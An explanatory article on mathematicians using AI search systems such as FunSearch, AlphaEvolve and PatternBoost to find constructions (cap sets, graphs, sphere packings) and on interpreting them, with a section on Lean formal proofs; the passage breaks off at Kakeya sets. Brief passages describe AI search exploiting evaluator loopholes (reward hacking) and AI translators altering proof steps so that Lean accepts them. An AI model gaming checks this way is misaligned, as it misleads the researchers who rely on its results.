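# How mathematicians work with AI search systems and interpret the constructions they find

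## Constructions, proofs and what it means to understand them

Mathematicians use AI search systems to find objects that people have failed to find by hand, such as arrangements of points in the plane or networks with unusual properties. Usually a person chooses the problem and writes a program that scores candidate objects, and the AI system generates many candidates. When the system finds a good one, people try to work out why it is good and whether the idea behind it applies elsewhere. The practice took its present form between 2021 and 2023. It has revived an old disagreement about whether mathematicians mainly want to establish facts or to understand them.

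### Half of an extremal problem

An extremal problem is a question about how large or small a quantity can be under given constraints. In a standard example, any two guests at a party are either friends or strangers. How many people can attend if no three of them are mutual friends and no three are mutual strangers?

Among five people, there may be no three who are all friends and no three who are all strangers. In one example, the people stand at the corners of a pentagon, with red lines joining friends and blue lines joining strangers. The five sides are red and the five diagonals are blue. Each of the ten possible groups of three contains at least one side and at least one diagonal, so no group is all red or all blue. The coloured pentagon is a construction, an explicit object that serves as evidence that something is possible.

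The pentagon leaves open whether some other colouring works for six or more guests. Proving that none does requires an argument that covers every colouring. Five lines run from any one of six guests, say Anna, to the others. Since there are only two colours, at least three of those lines share one. Suppose it is red, the colour for friends. If any two of the three people at the far ends are friends, they and Anna are three mutual friends. If no two of them are, those three are mutual strangers. The same reasoning works with the colours swapped, so five is the most guests the host can invite without having three mutual friends or three mutual strangers.

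In a maximisation problem like this one, a construction gives a lower bound, which is an achievable value, and the argument gives an upper bound, which no value can exceed. The problem is solved when the two bounds are equal. In many extremal problems under active study, the bounds are still far apart, and a better construction makes progress without solving the problem. Conjectures of the form "every object has this property" are an exception, because a single counterexample disproves them.

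A construction can also be a rule that produces an object for every size. If the host wants to avoid *k* mutual friends and *k* mutual strangers, the host can invite *k* − 1 groups of *k* − 1 people, all friends within a group and all strangers across groups. No *k* people are all friends, because the groups are too small, and any *k* people include two from the same group, so they are not all strangers. This works for every *k* and allows (*k* − 1)² guests. For *k* = 3, the pentagon allows five guests, one more than this rule, but the picture alone gives no hint about *k* = 4.

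The pentagon is more useful when described another way. If the guests are numbered 0 to 4, and two of them are friends exactly when the difference of their numbers leaves remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5, the result is the pentagon again. The numbers 1 and 4 are the nonzero remainders that squares leave on division by 5. The same recipe with 17 guests and division by 17 avoids four mutual friends and four mutual strangers. The grouping rule achieves this for only nine guests, and no arrangement of 18 works. Much of the human work on machine-found constructions is looking for such a description and then generalising, which means turning examples for particular sizes into a rule with a proof for all sizes.

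### Propose, score, vary

Constructions suit machines because they are hard to find and easy to check. A graph is a network of points, called vertices, joined by links, called edges. With 19 vertices, for example, there are 171 possible edges, each present or absent, which makes about 3 × 10⁵¹ graphs, far too many for any computer to go through. But a computer can often calculate the quantity of interest for a single graph almost at once, and the answer is the same whether the graph came from a theorem, a guess or a neural network.

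A program called the evaluator does this checking. It has to rank failed attempts as well as identify successful ones, because the search uses the ranking to improve. In *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, Wagner (2021) gives the example of searching for a large family of sets, none of which contains another. A family's score can be its size minus the number of pairs that break the rule. *RLGT* (2026) explains how to score graphs to test a conjecture that a quantity L never exceeds a quantity R. The score is L − R, so any graph with a positive score refutes the conjecture.

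Evolutionary search uses the evaluator in a loop. The computer generates candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the next round consists of variations on the best ones. The variations can be random changes, but since 2023 they have often come from a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and writes prose, code and proofs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, which pairs an LLM with an evaluator and looks for a short program that builds the object instead of looking for the object itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, follows the same pattern, as *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The LLM can be wrong most of the time without much harm, because the evaluator discards its errors.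 A flaw in the evaluator does more damage, because the search can exploit it to get a high score without solving the intended problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

### What a formal proof in Lean guarantees

A search of this kind cannot establish an upper bound unless it exhausts every possibility. Otherwise the bound needs a proof, and a reader of a long proof has to trust every line. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The software most popular with mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its shared library holds nearly 300,000 theorems that anyone can build on. Formalising used to be slow. Translating Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how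 densely equal spheres can pack, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof that leaves no gaps and adds no axioms of its own, the formal statement follows from Lean's three standard axioms and the definitions in the code. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends further checks for proofs that might be deceptive, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these. A tool called comparator matches the statement against a trusted copy and, on its strictest setting, runs the proof through several independently written kernels. The remaining risks are mostly unlikely, such as a bug that all the kernels share. The serious one is that the formal statement may not mean what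 its readers think it means, which no kernel can check.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the project that Kevin Buzzard leads at Imperial College London, gives a two-line example of how a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. The statement becomes false if it is typed into Lean using Lean's natural numbers, because those include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but a statement that is true and weaker than the advertised one is harder to catch. Some 290 of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. Reading the statement can also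 take considerable work. In the recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

A formal proof can also differ from the prose proof that it supposedly translates. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translator can change the meaning of a step to get code that Lean accepts. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. This doesn't matter to somebody who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, since the Lean proof stands by itself, but it does matter to somebody who reads the prose to learn why it is true.

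### The four-colour theorem and Thurston's essay

Even the party problem shows the difference between knowing that a result is true and knowing why. Six guests have 15 lines between them, so there are 32,768 colourings, and a computer can check them all in a moment. That would be a valid proof that six is too many. The argument about Anna is better because it explains why, and a version of it shows that for every *k* there is some number of guests beyond which *k* mutual friends or *k* mutual strangers must appear.

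Mathematicians met a much larger case of this in 1976. Francis Guthrie had asked in 1852 whether four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof stood for ten years before anyone noticed that it was wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough. They showed that every map must contain at least one configuration from a long list, and used a computer to check, case by case, that none of these can occur in a smallest map needing five colours. No person could realistically repeat the check by hand. Gonthier, who later formalised the theorem and described the work in *Formal Proof*, sees "a hint of defeat" in the 1976 triumph.

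William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the computer proof of the four colour theorem had little to do with doubt about the theorem or the proof. In his view, people wanted to understand the proof, and the computation did not help them do so. Some people did doubt it, however. When Haken's son Armin lectured on the problem at Berkeley, listeners over forty would not believe a proof by computer, while the younger ones distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculation. Gonthier's formal proof has since removed the grounds for doubt, but *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) notes that people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice. Their continued search is good evidence for Thurston's main point.

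Thurston held that mathematicians succeed to the extent that they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and he had a painful example from his own career. As a young man he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published them in a forbidding style. Within a couple of years others were leaving the field. Thurston thought it still had good questions, but newcomers could not follow the proofs and saw little credit left to earn. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent explanatory notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

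Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and cited his work as a case of "beautiful but insufficient hints". *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) observes that people who quote him often forget this. He was defending informal proof among experts against a charge of looseness, at a time when he considered formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant", though worth pursuing. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others need. Hales today explicitly puts reliability first, valuing mathematics for its consistency and the support it gives to science and civilisation.

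Every step of the four-colour proof can be inspected, but there are too many of them. With AI there is a further difficulty. Moradifam (2026) stresses in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that users cannot directly interpret how an LLM arrives at a suggestion. A construction can still be checked, because the object itself can be tested, but it may come without the reasons a human discoverer could have given.

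### Two results from 2021

In two projects that predate the LLM-based systems, people already supplied those reasons. The first concerned knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and topologists describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. Some invariants come from the geometry of the space around the knot, while another, a whole number called the signature, comes from algebra. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds. They trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, to predict the signature from the geometry. Its predictions were well above chance, so they measured which inputs affected them most. Three stood out: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary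 parts of the meridional translation μ. Together these describe a parallelogram.

The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope, equal to the real part of λ/μ, which measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. The slope is close to twice the signature. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a knot with signature −8 and slope about −18.6. The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large datasets agreed with this conjecture, but the team found counterexamples among knots built from a special kind of braid. The theorem they finally proved divides the volume by the cube of the injectivity radius, which is small where the space around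 the knot is pinched. The radius is not very small for most knots, which helps explain why the data had fit the first conjecture so well.

Ernest Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, divided the knot project into eleven steps and found that two used machine learning. He also noted that the slope alone predicts the signature with 78% accuracy, the same as the network achieved with all twelve inputs, so conventional statistics would probably have been enough. This objection is fair for the knots but weaker for a companion result in algebra, where Davis grants that analysis of the network identified a feature the mathematicians had not anticipated.

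In a project of the same year, Wagner searched for the objects themselves. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A neural network builds a graph by deciding whether to include each possible edge in turn, and it receives a score only when the graph is complete. The program keeps the best-scoring graphs of each round, adjusts the network to make the choices that produced them more likely, and starts again. One target was a conjecture that in any connected graph with *n* vertices, two standard quantities (the largest eigenvalue and the matching number) add up to at least √(*n* − 1) + 1. After a few hours on an ordinary PC, the network found a counterexample with 19 vertices. Its sum is about 5.16, and the conjecture requires at least 5.24. Wagner learned afterwards that someone had already refuted the conjecture with a graph of 600 vertices.

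The network failed to find a counterexample to his next target, a conjecture that a certain sum, which depends on the distances between vertices, is positive for every connected graph with at least four vertices. After the network had spent several days searching graphs with 30 vertices, the lowest value was still about 0.4. But Wagner noticed that the best graphs all had essentially the same shape, a long path with a cluster of extra vertices around a point near its middle. He stopped the run and enlarged the shape himself. With a path of 13 vertices and 190 more attached to a single vertex next to its midpoint, the sum is negative, which disproves the conjecture. That graph has 203 vertices and 20,503 possible edges, compared with 435 possible edges in the graphs that the network had been searching.

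## FunSearch and the cap set problem

A cap set is a collection of vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. Working modulo 3 means keeping only the remainder on division by 3, so 1 + 2 counts as 0. In two dimensions there are nine vectors, and {00, 01, 10, 11} is a cap set because its four triples have sums 11, 12, 21 and 22, none of which is 00.

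A quicker check uses the fact that three vectors sum to zero exactly when, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different. Players of the card game Set, which Scientific American used to introduce the problem, look for three cards related in this way. Three entries chosen from 0 and 1 cannot all be different, so three vectors without a 2 sum to zero only if they are identical. The 2ⁿ vectors without a 2 therefore form a cap set in every dimension *n*.

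Larger cap sets exist, but mathematicians know the maximum size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496 of them.

Mathematicians also ask how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension. Joining every vector of one cap set end to end with every vector of another gives a cap set whose size is the product of the two sizes. A cap set of size *s* in dimension *n* therefore shows that the growth rate per dimension is at least the *n*th root of *s*. The vectors without a 2 give a lower bound of 2, and the 112 vectors in dimension 6 give about 2.196. In 2022 Fred Tyrrell raised the bound to 2.2180 by combining small cap sets in a more elaborate way. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved the best upper bound, 2.756, in 2017. Mathematicians disagree about where the true value lies between these bounds.

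### A greedy program with one function left open

Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, later joined the Google DeepMind team that built FunSearch. For cap sets, the team hand-wrote a simple program they call the skeleton. It starts with an empty set and goes through all the vectors in order of priority, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple with two vectors already in the set. The skeleton stays fixed while the LLM rewrites the priority function, a few lines of code that assign a number to each vector. The skeleton produces a valid cap set even if the priority function is bad, so the evaluator only has to count the vectors in the set.

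The first priority function gives every vector the same number. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so in dimension 2 it selects 00, 01, 10 and 11. In dimension 8 it selects the 256 vectors without a 2, and FunSearch improves on that only by finding a better order.

To get a new function, the system takes two high-scoring ones from its database and labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1. It sends both to the LLM, along with the header of an empty version 2 for the LLM to fill in. An evaluator runs the result and discards it if it crashes or takes too long. Otherwise the function enters the database with its score. The LLM was Codey, a Google model for writing code, with no extra training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues drew on the order of a million samples from it.

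A search like this can get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, or islands, and each prompt uses functions from only one of them. Every four hours it empties the five islands whose best scores are lowest and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island. Within an island it selects for high scores and, among functions with equal results, for shorter code. On one test problem the full system succeeded in two runs out of five. Three reduced versions, one with a single island, one without the skeleton and one without the evolutionary loop, never succeeded. Each version was run only five times, but the reduced versions also had lower average scores.

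### Reading the code behind 512 vectors

In dimension 8, four of 140 runs found a cap set with 512 vectors, 16 more than the old record. The researchers started with the list of vectors and were surprised to see that the first 128 contained no zeros. The next 256 had four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. A cap set has no natural order, so they could see these blocks only because the priority function had sorted the vectors.

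There are 256 vectors without a zero in dimension 8, so the 128 in the set were exactly half of them. To find out which half, the team looked at the code again. A vector's priority depended heavily on whether certain pairs of entries were equal: the second and the last, the third and the second to last, and the fourth and the third to last. The team called each equality a reflection. The 128 vectors were those with at least two of the three reflections.

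Reflections also helped to describe the other two blocks, though the researchers had to add further conditions. They then wrote their own short program, which lists the 512 vectors directly, with no greedy selection. The program resembles the Hill cap, a known construction of the 112 vectors in dimension 6, and the researchers suggested studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions. Their program still simply lists 24 permitted patterns for the vectors with four nonzero entries and eight for those with five. It describes the set far better than 512 rows of digits, but it doesn't explain the choice of patterns or provide a rule for other dimensions.

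### The symmetry that improved the bound

The new set did not improve the lower bound on the growth rate, because the eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, less than the Hill cap already gives. To raise the bound, the team searched for admissible sets, the recipes that Tyrrell had used. An admissible set also consists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, but each entry stands for one of three small cap sets, whose vectors fill the corresponding block of much longer vectors. Any three vectors in an admissible set must have a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2 in some order. The team looked for admissible sets in which all vectors have the same number of nonzero entries and no two have them in exactly the same positions. With 12 positions and seven nonzero entries, there can be at most 792 vectors. FunSearch found an admissible set of this size, which raised the lower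 bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

To understand how the winning function worked, the researchers read it and also ran FunSearch again with a slightly different score, which subtracted one millionth of a point for every vector outside the set that had a higher priority than some vector inside it. They guessed that a function needing less correction from the skeleton would be easier to interpret. The new function was longer, but it made several regularities easier to see. A position's number mattered only through its remainder when divided by 4, and each condition compared entries four or eight places apart. The 12 positions therefore fell into four groups of three, and cycling the entries within a group left the priority unchanged.

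This did not guarantee that the set itself had the same symmetry, because the skeleton might have accepted a vector and rejected its rotated copy. The team checked and found that the set did have the symmetry.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues then guessed that large symmetric sets might exist in other sizes, and rewrote the skeleton to build only symmetric ones. Each group of three positions now needs only one symbol with seven possible values, one for each usable kind of triple. With 24 positions there are about 5.8 million strings of symbols, compared with 282 billion vectors in the unrestricted problem. They proved that any collection of these strings that meets a suitable condition expands into a valid admissible set. In this smaller space FunSearch found a full-size set of 3,003 vectors with 15 positions, which it had failed to find without the restriction, and this raised the bound to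 2.2194. A set of 237,984 vectors with 24 positions, about two thirds of the conceivable maximum, raised it to 2.2202.

More than four fifths of the total improvement thus came after people had read the code and changed the search. In three of five unrestricted runs, FunSearch found a full-size set with 12 positions, and all three sets had the symmetry, although fewer than 1% of such sets do. This is probably because a short program tends to treat different positions alike.

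In Google DeepMind's announcement of FunSearch (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), Ellenberg calls the solutions conceptually much richer than a list of numbers and adds, "When I study them, I learn something."

The symmetry remained useful after FunSearch's record was beaten. *X-evolve* (2025), another LLM-based search, also restricted itself to symmetric admissible sets and reached a growth rate of 2.2203 with 27 positions. But no single cap set can reach the true growth rate, however large it is or however much computing power is used to find it. In *Problems from BCC30* (2024), Tyrrell asked whether, for every cap set, some cap set in a higher dimension gives a better growth rate. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (2026) proves that one always does. From any cap set with *s* vectors, the proof makes a suitable pair of cap sets in twice the dimension,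 each with *s*² vectors. It then divides a long vector into *r* blocks, sets one block to zero and fills the others from the pair. There are *r* choices for the zero block, and once *r* is larger than *s*², these choices add more vectors than are lost by setting a block to zero. People therefore need families of constructions to approach the true growth rate.

The largest recent advance came from a new kind of construction. In *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, Lu (2026) proves that the rate is above 2.2292. Naslund had earlier announced a lower bound of 2.22175. Earlier methods used building blocks that were free of forbidden triples. Lu allows these triples inside the blocks but combines the blocks so that none remain in the final set. The increase from 2.2202 to 2.2292 is about four times FunSearch's whole improvement.

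### Are short programs easier to understand?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that most objects mathematicians care about have structure, so a short program can describe them, and people can read a short program more easily than a long list. The set of 237,984 vectors, for example, comes from a function of fewer than 20 lines. The researchers could also read FunSearch's strategy from its code for bin packing, the task of fitting items that arrive one at a time into as few containers as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest container with room for it. FunSearch's functions do this only when the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more space, which avoids gaps too small for any later item.

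In the cap set work, shorter functions were not always clearer. The longer of the two functions revealed the symmetry more plainly, and some of the later functions are short but obscure. One that gives a bound of 2.2200 adds up products of neighbouring entries for no visible reason, and the team reports no new idea from it. People can examine code, but they may have to rewrite it or search for a more readable version before they understand it.

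The researchers also suggest that FunSearch loosely favours objects of low Kolmogorov complexity, which are those a very short program can produce. Ernest Davis, the critic of the 2021 knot project, objects to this in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). He points out that a program of about 40 lines can find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, though it would take absurdly long to run. A search that really minimised program length would produce that useless program. He is right about the formal concept, but the informal idea that the system leans towards regular objects has better support, since all three full-size sets with 12 positions were symmetric.

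### Davis on how much FunSearch showed

Davis's main complaint is about the LLM's part in the result. The LLM is given two functions and the heading of a third, millions of times over, while the evolutionary program does all the work of directing the search. He argues that an AI with superhuman mathematical ability, put in the LLM's place, would have no chance to use that ability. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) similarly describes the procedure as a form of enumeration and argues that it is wrong to say the LLM understood something about cap sets. Davis slightly overstates his case when he writes that nobody tells the LLM what the problem is, because the one-line description of the priority function mentions the cap set. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues, who developed FunSearch, largely agree with him. They believe that the LLM makes little use of context,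 and they treat it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

Even so, the LLM made a large difference. On the problem with 15 positions, the team compared it with hand-designed random edits to the code. The initial function falls 1,161 vectors short of the full 3,003. According to figures Davis obtained from the team, the best run with the LLM was 468 short after 840 calls and 75 short after about 88,500, and it reached the full set after 1.7 million. The random edits took more than a million programs to come within 800 and had come no closer than 240 after 50 million. The LLM's ability to write sensible code evidently helped a great deal, whether or not that counts as mathematical understanding.

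Davis also asked whether the team had tried other problems and left out the failures, a question the article does not address. He thought the skeleton surprisingly crude, since it fixes every priority in advance and ignores which vectors are already in the set. The article's supplement partly answers this criticism by reporting that the researchers had tried functions that take the current set into account and had done no better. When Davis asked about reinforcement learning, Alhussein Fawzi of the FunSearch team replied by email that an early attempt to search for the constructions directly had not scaled to large problems.

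Davis called the exchange between people and program the most interesting aspect of the project. He gave Ellenberg 99.99% of the credit, though the FunSearch article says only that "we" noticed the symmetry. He doubted that such exchanges would happen often and judged FunSearch one of the least promising ways to apply AI to mathematics. Later results have weakened that forecast. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) counts thirteen mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve, a successor built on the same basic idea, had succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

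### PatternBoost and objects without a program

A machine can also search for the object itself, leaving any description of it to people. *PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) alternates between two steps. First, a simple local search improves many objects by making small changes. Then a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, trains on the best of them and generates new ones in the same style, which become the starting points for the next local search.

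Their introductory example asks for the largest number of edges in a graph with 20 vertices and no triangles. The answer, 100, has long been known. The researchers ran the local search 40,000 times from an empty graph. It typically ended with about 66 edges and twice reached 99. They then trained a small transformer on the best quarter of the results and had it write 100,000 strings of symbols meant to represent new graphs. Only 37,000 of the strings had the right length to be graphs. The local search repaired and extended these, and 46 ended with 100 edges. After five more rounds, nearly everything the transformer produced was a complete bipartite graph, in which the vertices form two groups and the edges are exactly the pairs with one vertex from each.

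The output does not include that description. Each graph is a string of 190 zeros and ones, and the 46 best strings all differ, though they represent the same graph with its vertices numbered differently. Someone has to draw a few of them and notice the two groups. That is easy here, but in most problems of this kind the best objects have no such simple description. PatternBoost has still produced valuable results, including a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years.

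### FunSearch for working mathematicians

The team estimated that a two-day run in the original experiments, generating two million programs, cost $800 to $1,400. This was not very expensive by industrial standards, but the run also required a distributed system of LLMs and evaluators. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, released a version of FunSearch for mathematicians with no background in machine learning. The user edits a short piece of Python code and picks a commercial or open LLM, and a run costs between 50 cents and $20.

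The researchers tested it on three problems and beat no records. On cap sets in dimension 8, the best of eight runs with each of seven LLMs gave 448 vectors, compared with the known 512. This is not surprising, since the original system found 512 in only four of 140 much larger runs. The result also eases the researchers' worry that newer LLMs might have seen the published record-breaking program in training, since none of them reproduced it. On the second problem, which concerns patterns of integers that matter for gaps between primes, the result was 582, compared with a record of 672.

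More expensive LLMs did not do reliably better. Two of the cheapest found the cap sets of size 448, while GPT-4o, at $20 a run, found none larger than 397. Long runs were also poor value. With one Gemini model, the researchers compared eight short runs, costing $4 in total, with long runs costing $25 each. The best short run beat the long ones on two of the three problems and tied with the better long run on the third. The researchers suspect that the LLM is too strongly influenced by its own earlier functions, which keep reappearing in the prompt.

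The third problem asks for as many points as possible on a square grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. On a 64 × 64 grid, FunSearch found 96 points. PatternBoost had found 110, but with far more computation and a starting collection that already contained sets of 108. Ellenberg and his colleagues still learned some mathematics from the priority functions, which almost always gave high values to points near the edge of the grid. On reflection, they saw that this was because a triangle is isosceles when a certain quadratic expression in the differences between coordinates equals zero. When the points are far apart, the differences are large and the expression is less likely to be exactly zero. This is obvious in hindsight, but they admit that it had not occurred to them before they saw the machines' output.

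Because FunSearch produces a function, Ellenberg and colleagues could also run that function on grids of other sizes. Functions evolved on a 9 × 9 grid did better than random priorities on much larger ones. To test whether the preference for edges explained all of this advantage, they joined the opposite sides of the grid so that it had no edges. The advantage shrank but did not disappear, and they do not know what accounts for the rest.

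Changes that don't matter mathematically sometimes had a large effect on the search. When the skeleton started with a full grid and removed points in order of priority, the evolved functions did worse on average than a random order. The researchers also tried the improvement Davis had in mind, a function that looks at the points chosen so far before it picks the next one. It did worse than the simple version, although they had good reason to expect it to help, because a chess program that ranked all its moves before the game would play terribly. Symmetry helped again, though this time the researchers imposed it from the start. On a 32 × 32 grid, where the maximum is 56, symmetric priorities produced 52 points and unrestricted ones produced 46.

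## AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and the finite-field results that people took further

AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of code, up to hundreds of lines long and in any programming language, while FunSearch rewrites a single short function. AlphaEvolve's evaluator can run for hours on many processors, while FunSearch's had to return a score within 20 minutes on one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples from its LLM, Google's Gemini, while FunSearch used millions from its own. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger LLM.

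In January 2025, Terence Tao of UCLA and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began testing AlphaEvolve with Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Zsolt Wagner, two mathematicians at Google DeepMind. Wagner had used a neural network to look for counterexamples in 2021. For a few months the four gave AlphaEvolve a new problem every day or two. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 67 problems, including the failures. The problems came mostly from analysis, combinatorics and geometry, and some already had known answers.

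### Programs that search and programs that build

In the time an LLM takes to produce one candidate, such as a graph or a set of points, an ordinary search can score thousands or even millions. AlphaEvolve's search mode therefore has the LLM write search programs instead, so that one call can lead to a search through millions of candidates. Each program starts from the best object found so far and has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. Its score is the score of the best object it finds. Programs that search broadly tend to do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments do well later, so a record may come from a series of quite different programs.

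The team arrived at this design after an earlier one failed. On their first problem, they asked AlphaEvolve for a mathematical function directly. LLM calls were the bottleneck, so the team made the evaluator also score thousands of simple variations of each function. These variations came from a fixed list, which worked badly but led to the idea of letting the LLM write the variations.

Code evolved in search mode lacks much of what made FunSearch's output useful to read. The winning program searches for the object and need not describe how the object is built, though people can still study the object itself.

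In generaliser mode, the program has to build an object for any size *n*, and the evaluator averages its scores over a range of sizes, so a program that scores well may express a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found this mode harder to use, but it led to some of their most exciting results. It worked better when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small *n*, perhaps because there was less to imitate and a program needed a real pattern to score well. In this mode, AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for the sixth problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a tiling puzzle that no leading LLM could solve at the time, but it could not prove that the arrangement was the best.

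### Evaluators and hints

People chose the problems and wrote the evaluators and prompts. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. The evaluator had to reward partial progress. For example, the kissing problem is to find the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The team fixed the number of spheres in advance and added a penalty for each overlap, equal to the distance by which the two spheres were too close. A total penalty of zero means the arrangement is valid. AlphaEvolve brought the penalty for 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so close to zero that a short mathematical argument could turn the result into an exact arrangement. The previous record was 592. People also had to close loopholes in their evaluators, because AlphaEvolve was very good at exploiting them.

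Hints could greatly improve AlphaEvolve's results. A difference basis for *n* is a set of whole numbers whose differences include everything from 1 to *n*, such as {0, 1, 4, 6} for *n* = 6. Mathematicians measure its efficiency by squaring the number of elements and dividing by *n*, and lower is better. The example gives 16/6, or about 2.667. The record was 2.6571, from 128 numbers whose differences cover everything up to 6,166. AlphaEvolve could not beat it unaided, but reached 2.6390 after the team supplied code for a classical family called Singer difference sets.

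Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. It tended to get as much as possible out of the advice in the prompt while keeping the gist of it. Encouragement seemed to help too. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that adding phrases such as "You can do this" improved the results, and that the team doesn't know why.

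### 23 improvements, 36 ties

According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight. The improvements were generally small, such as the one extra sphere in 11 dimensions.

Some of the ties are weak evidence of AlphaEvolve's ability to search. The best function for several classical inequalities is the Gaussian, or bell curve, and AlphaEvolve often proposed it almost at once, presumably because these inequalities were in the LLM's training data. In his blog post *math discovery at scale* (2025), Tao describes having to disguise such problems heavily before the system would try anything else.

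The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is a better test, because the LLM did not seem to recognise the team's formulation. Mathematicians know that the best constant is about 1.5675. Search mode reached 1.5080, just past the natural guess of 3/2. In generaliser mode, AlphaEvolve quickly reached 3/2 and then got stuck. With hints from the literature, it reached about 1.533.

Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that experts using ordinary computational or theoretical methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team, who were not experts in many of these areas, needed a day or two for each. Georgiev and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool where progress requires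 a deep new idea.

This claim is believable, partly because the team published its failures, which Davis had asked about in the case of FunSearch. But the 67 problems are not a random sample of mathematics, since the team mostly picked problems where the goal is to find an object with a good numerical score. AlphaEvolve also struggled with some problems of this kind, including one in analytic number theory where even expert hints did not help it use the structure of the primes.

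### Kakeya sets and the chain from code to Lean

The problem that people took furthest comes from geometry over finite fields. For a prime *p*, the finite field with *p* elements consists of the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 with arithmetic modulo *p*. The plane over this field has *p*² points (*x*, *y*). A line consists of the *p* points reached by starting at one point and repeatedly adding the same nonzero step. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to make it as small as possible.

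A good Kakeya set in the plane consists of the points for which *y* + *x*² is a square modulo *p*, where *p* is odd, together with a vertical line. For each slope *a*, the set contains the line *y* = *ax* + *a*²/4, because *y* + *x*² equals (*x* + *a*/2)² along it. When *p* = 5, the squares are 0, 1 and 4, so three points satisfy the condition for each of the five values of *x*. Two more points complete a vertical line, for a total of 17 out of 25, which is the smallest possible in this plane. For large *p*, the same construction contains about half of all points and is again the smallest possible.

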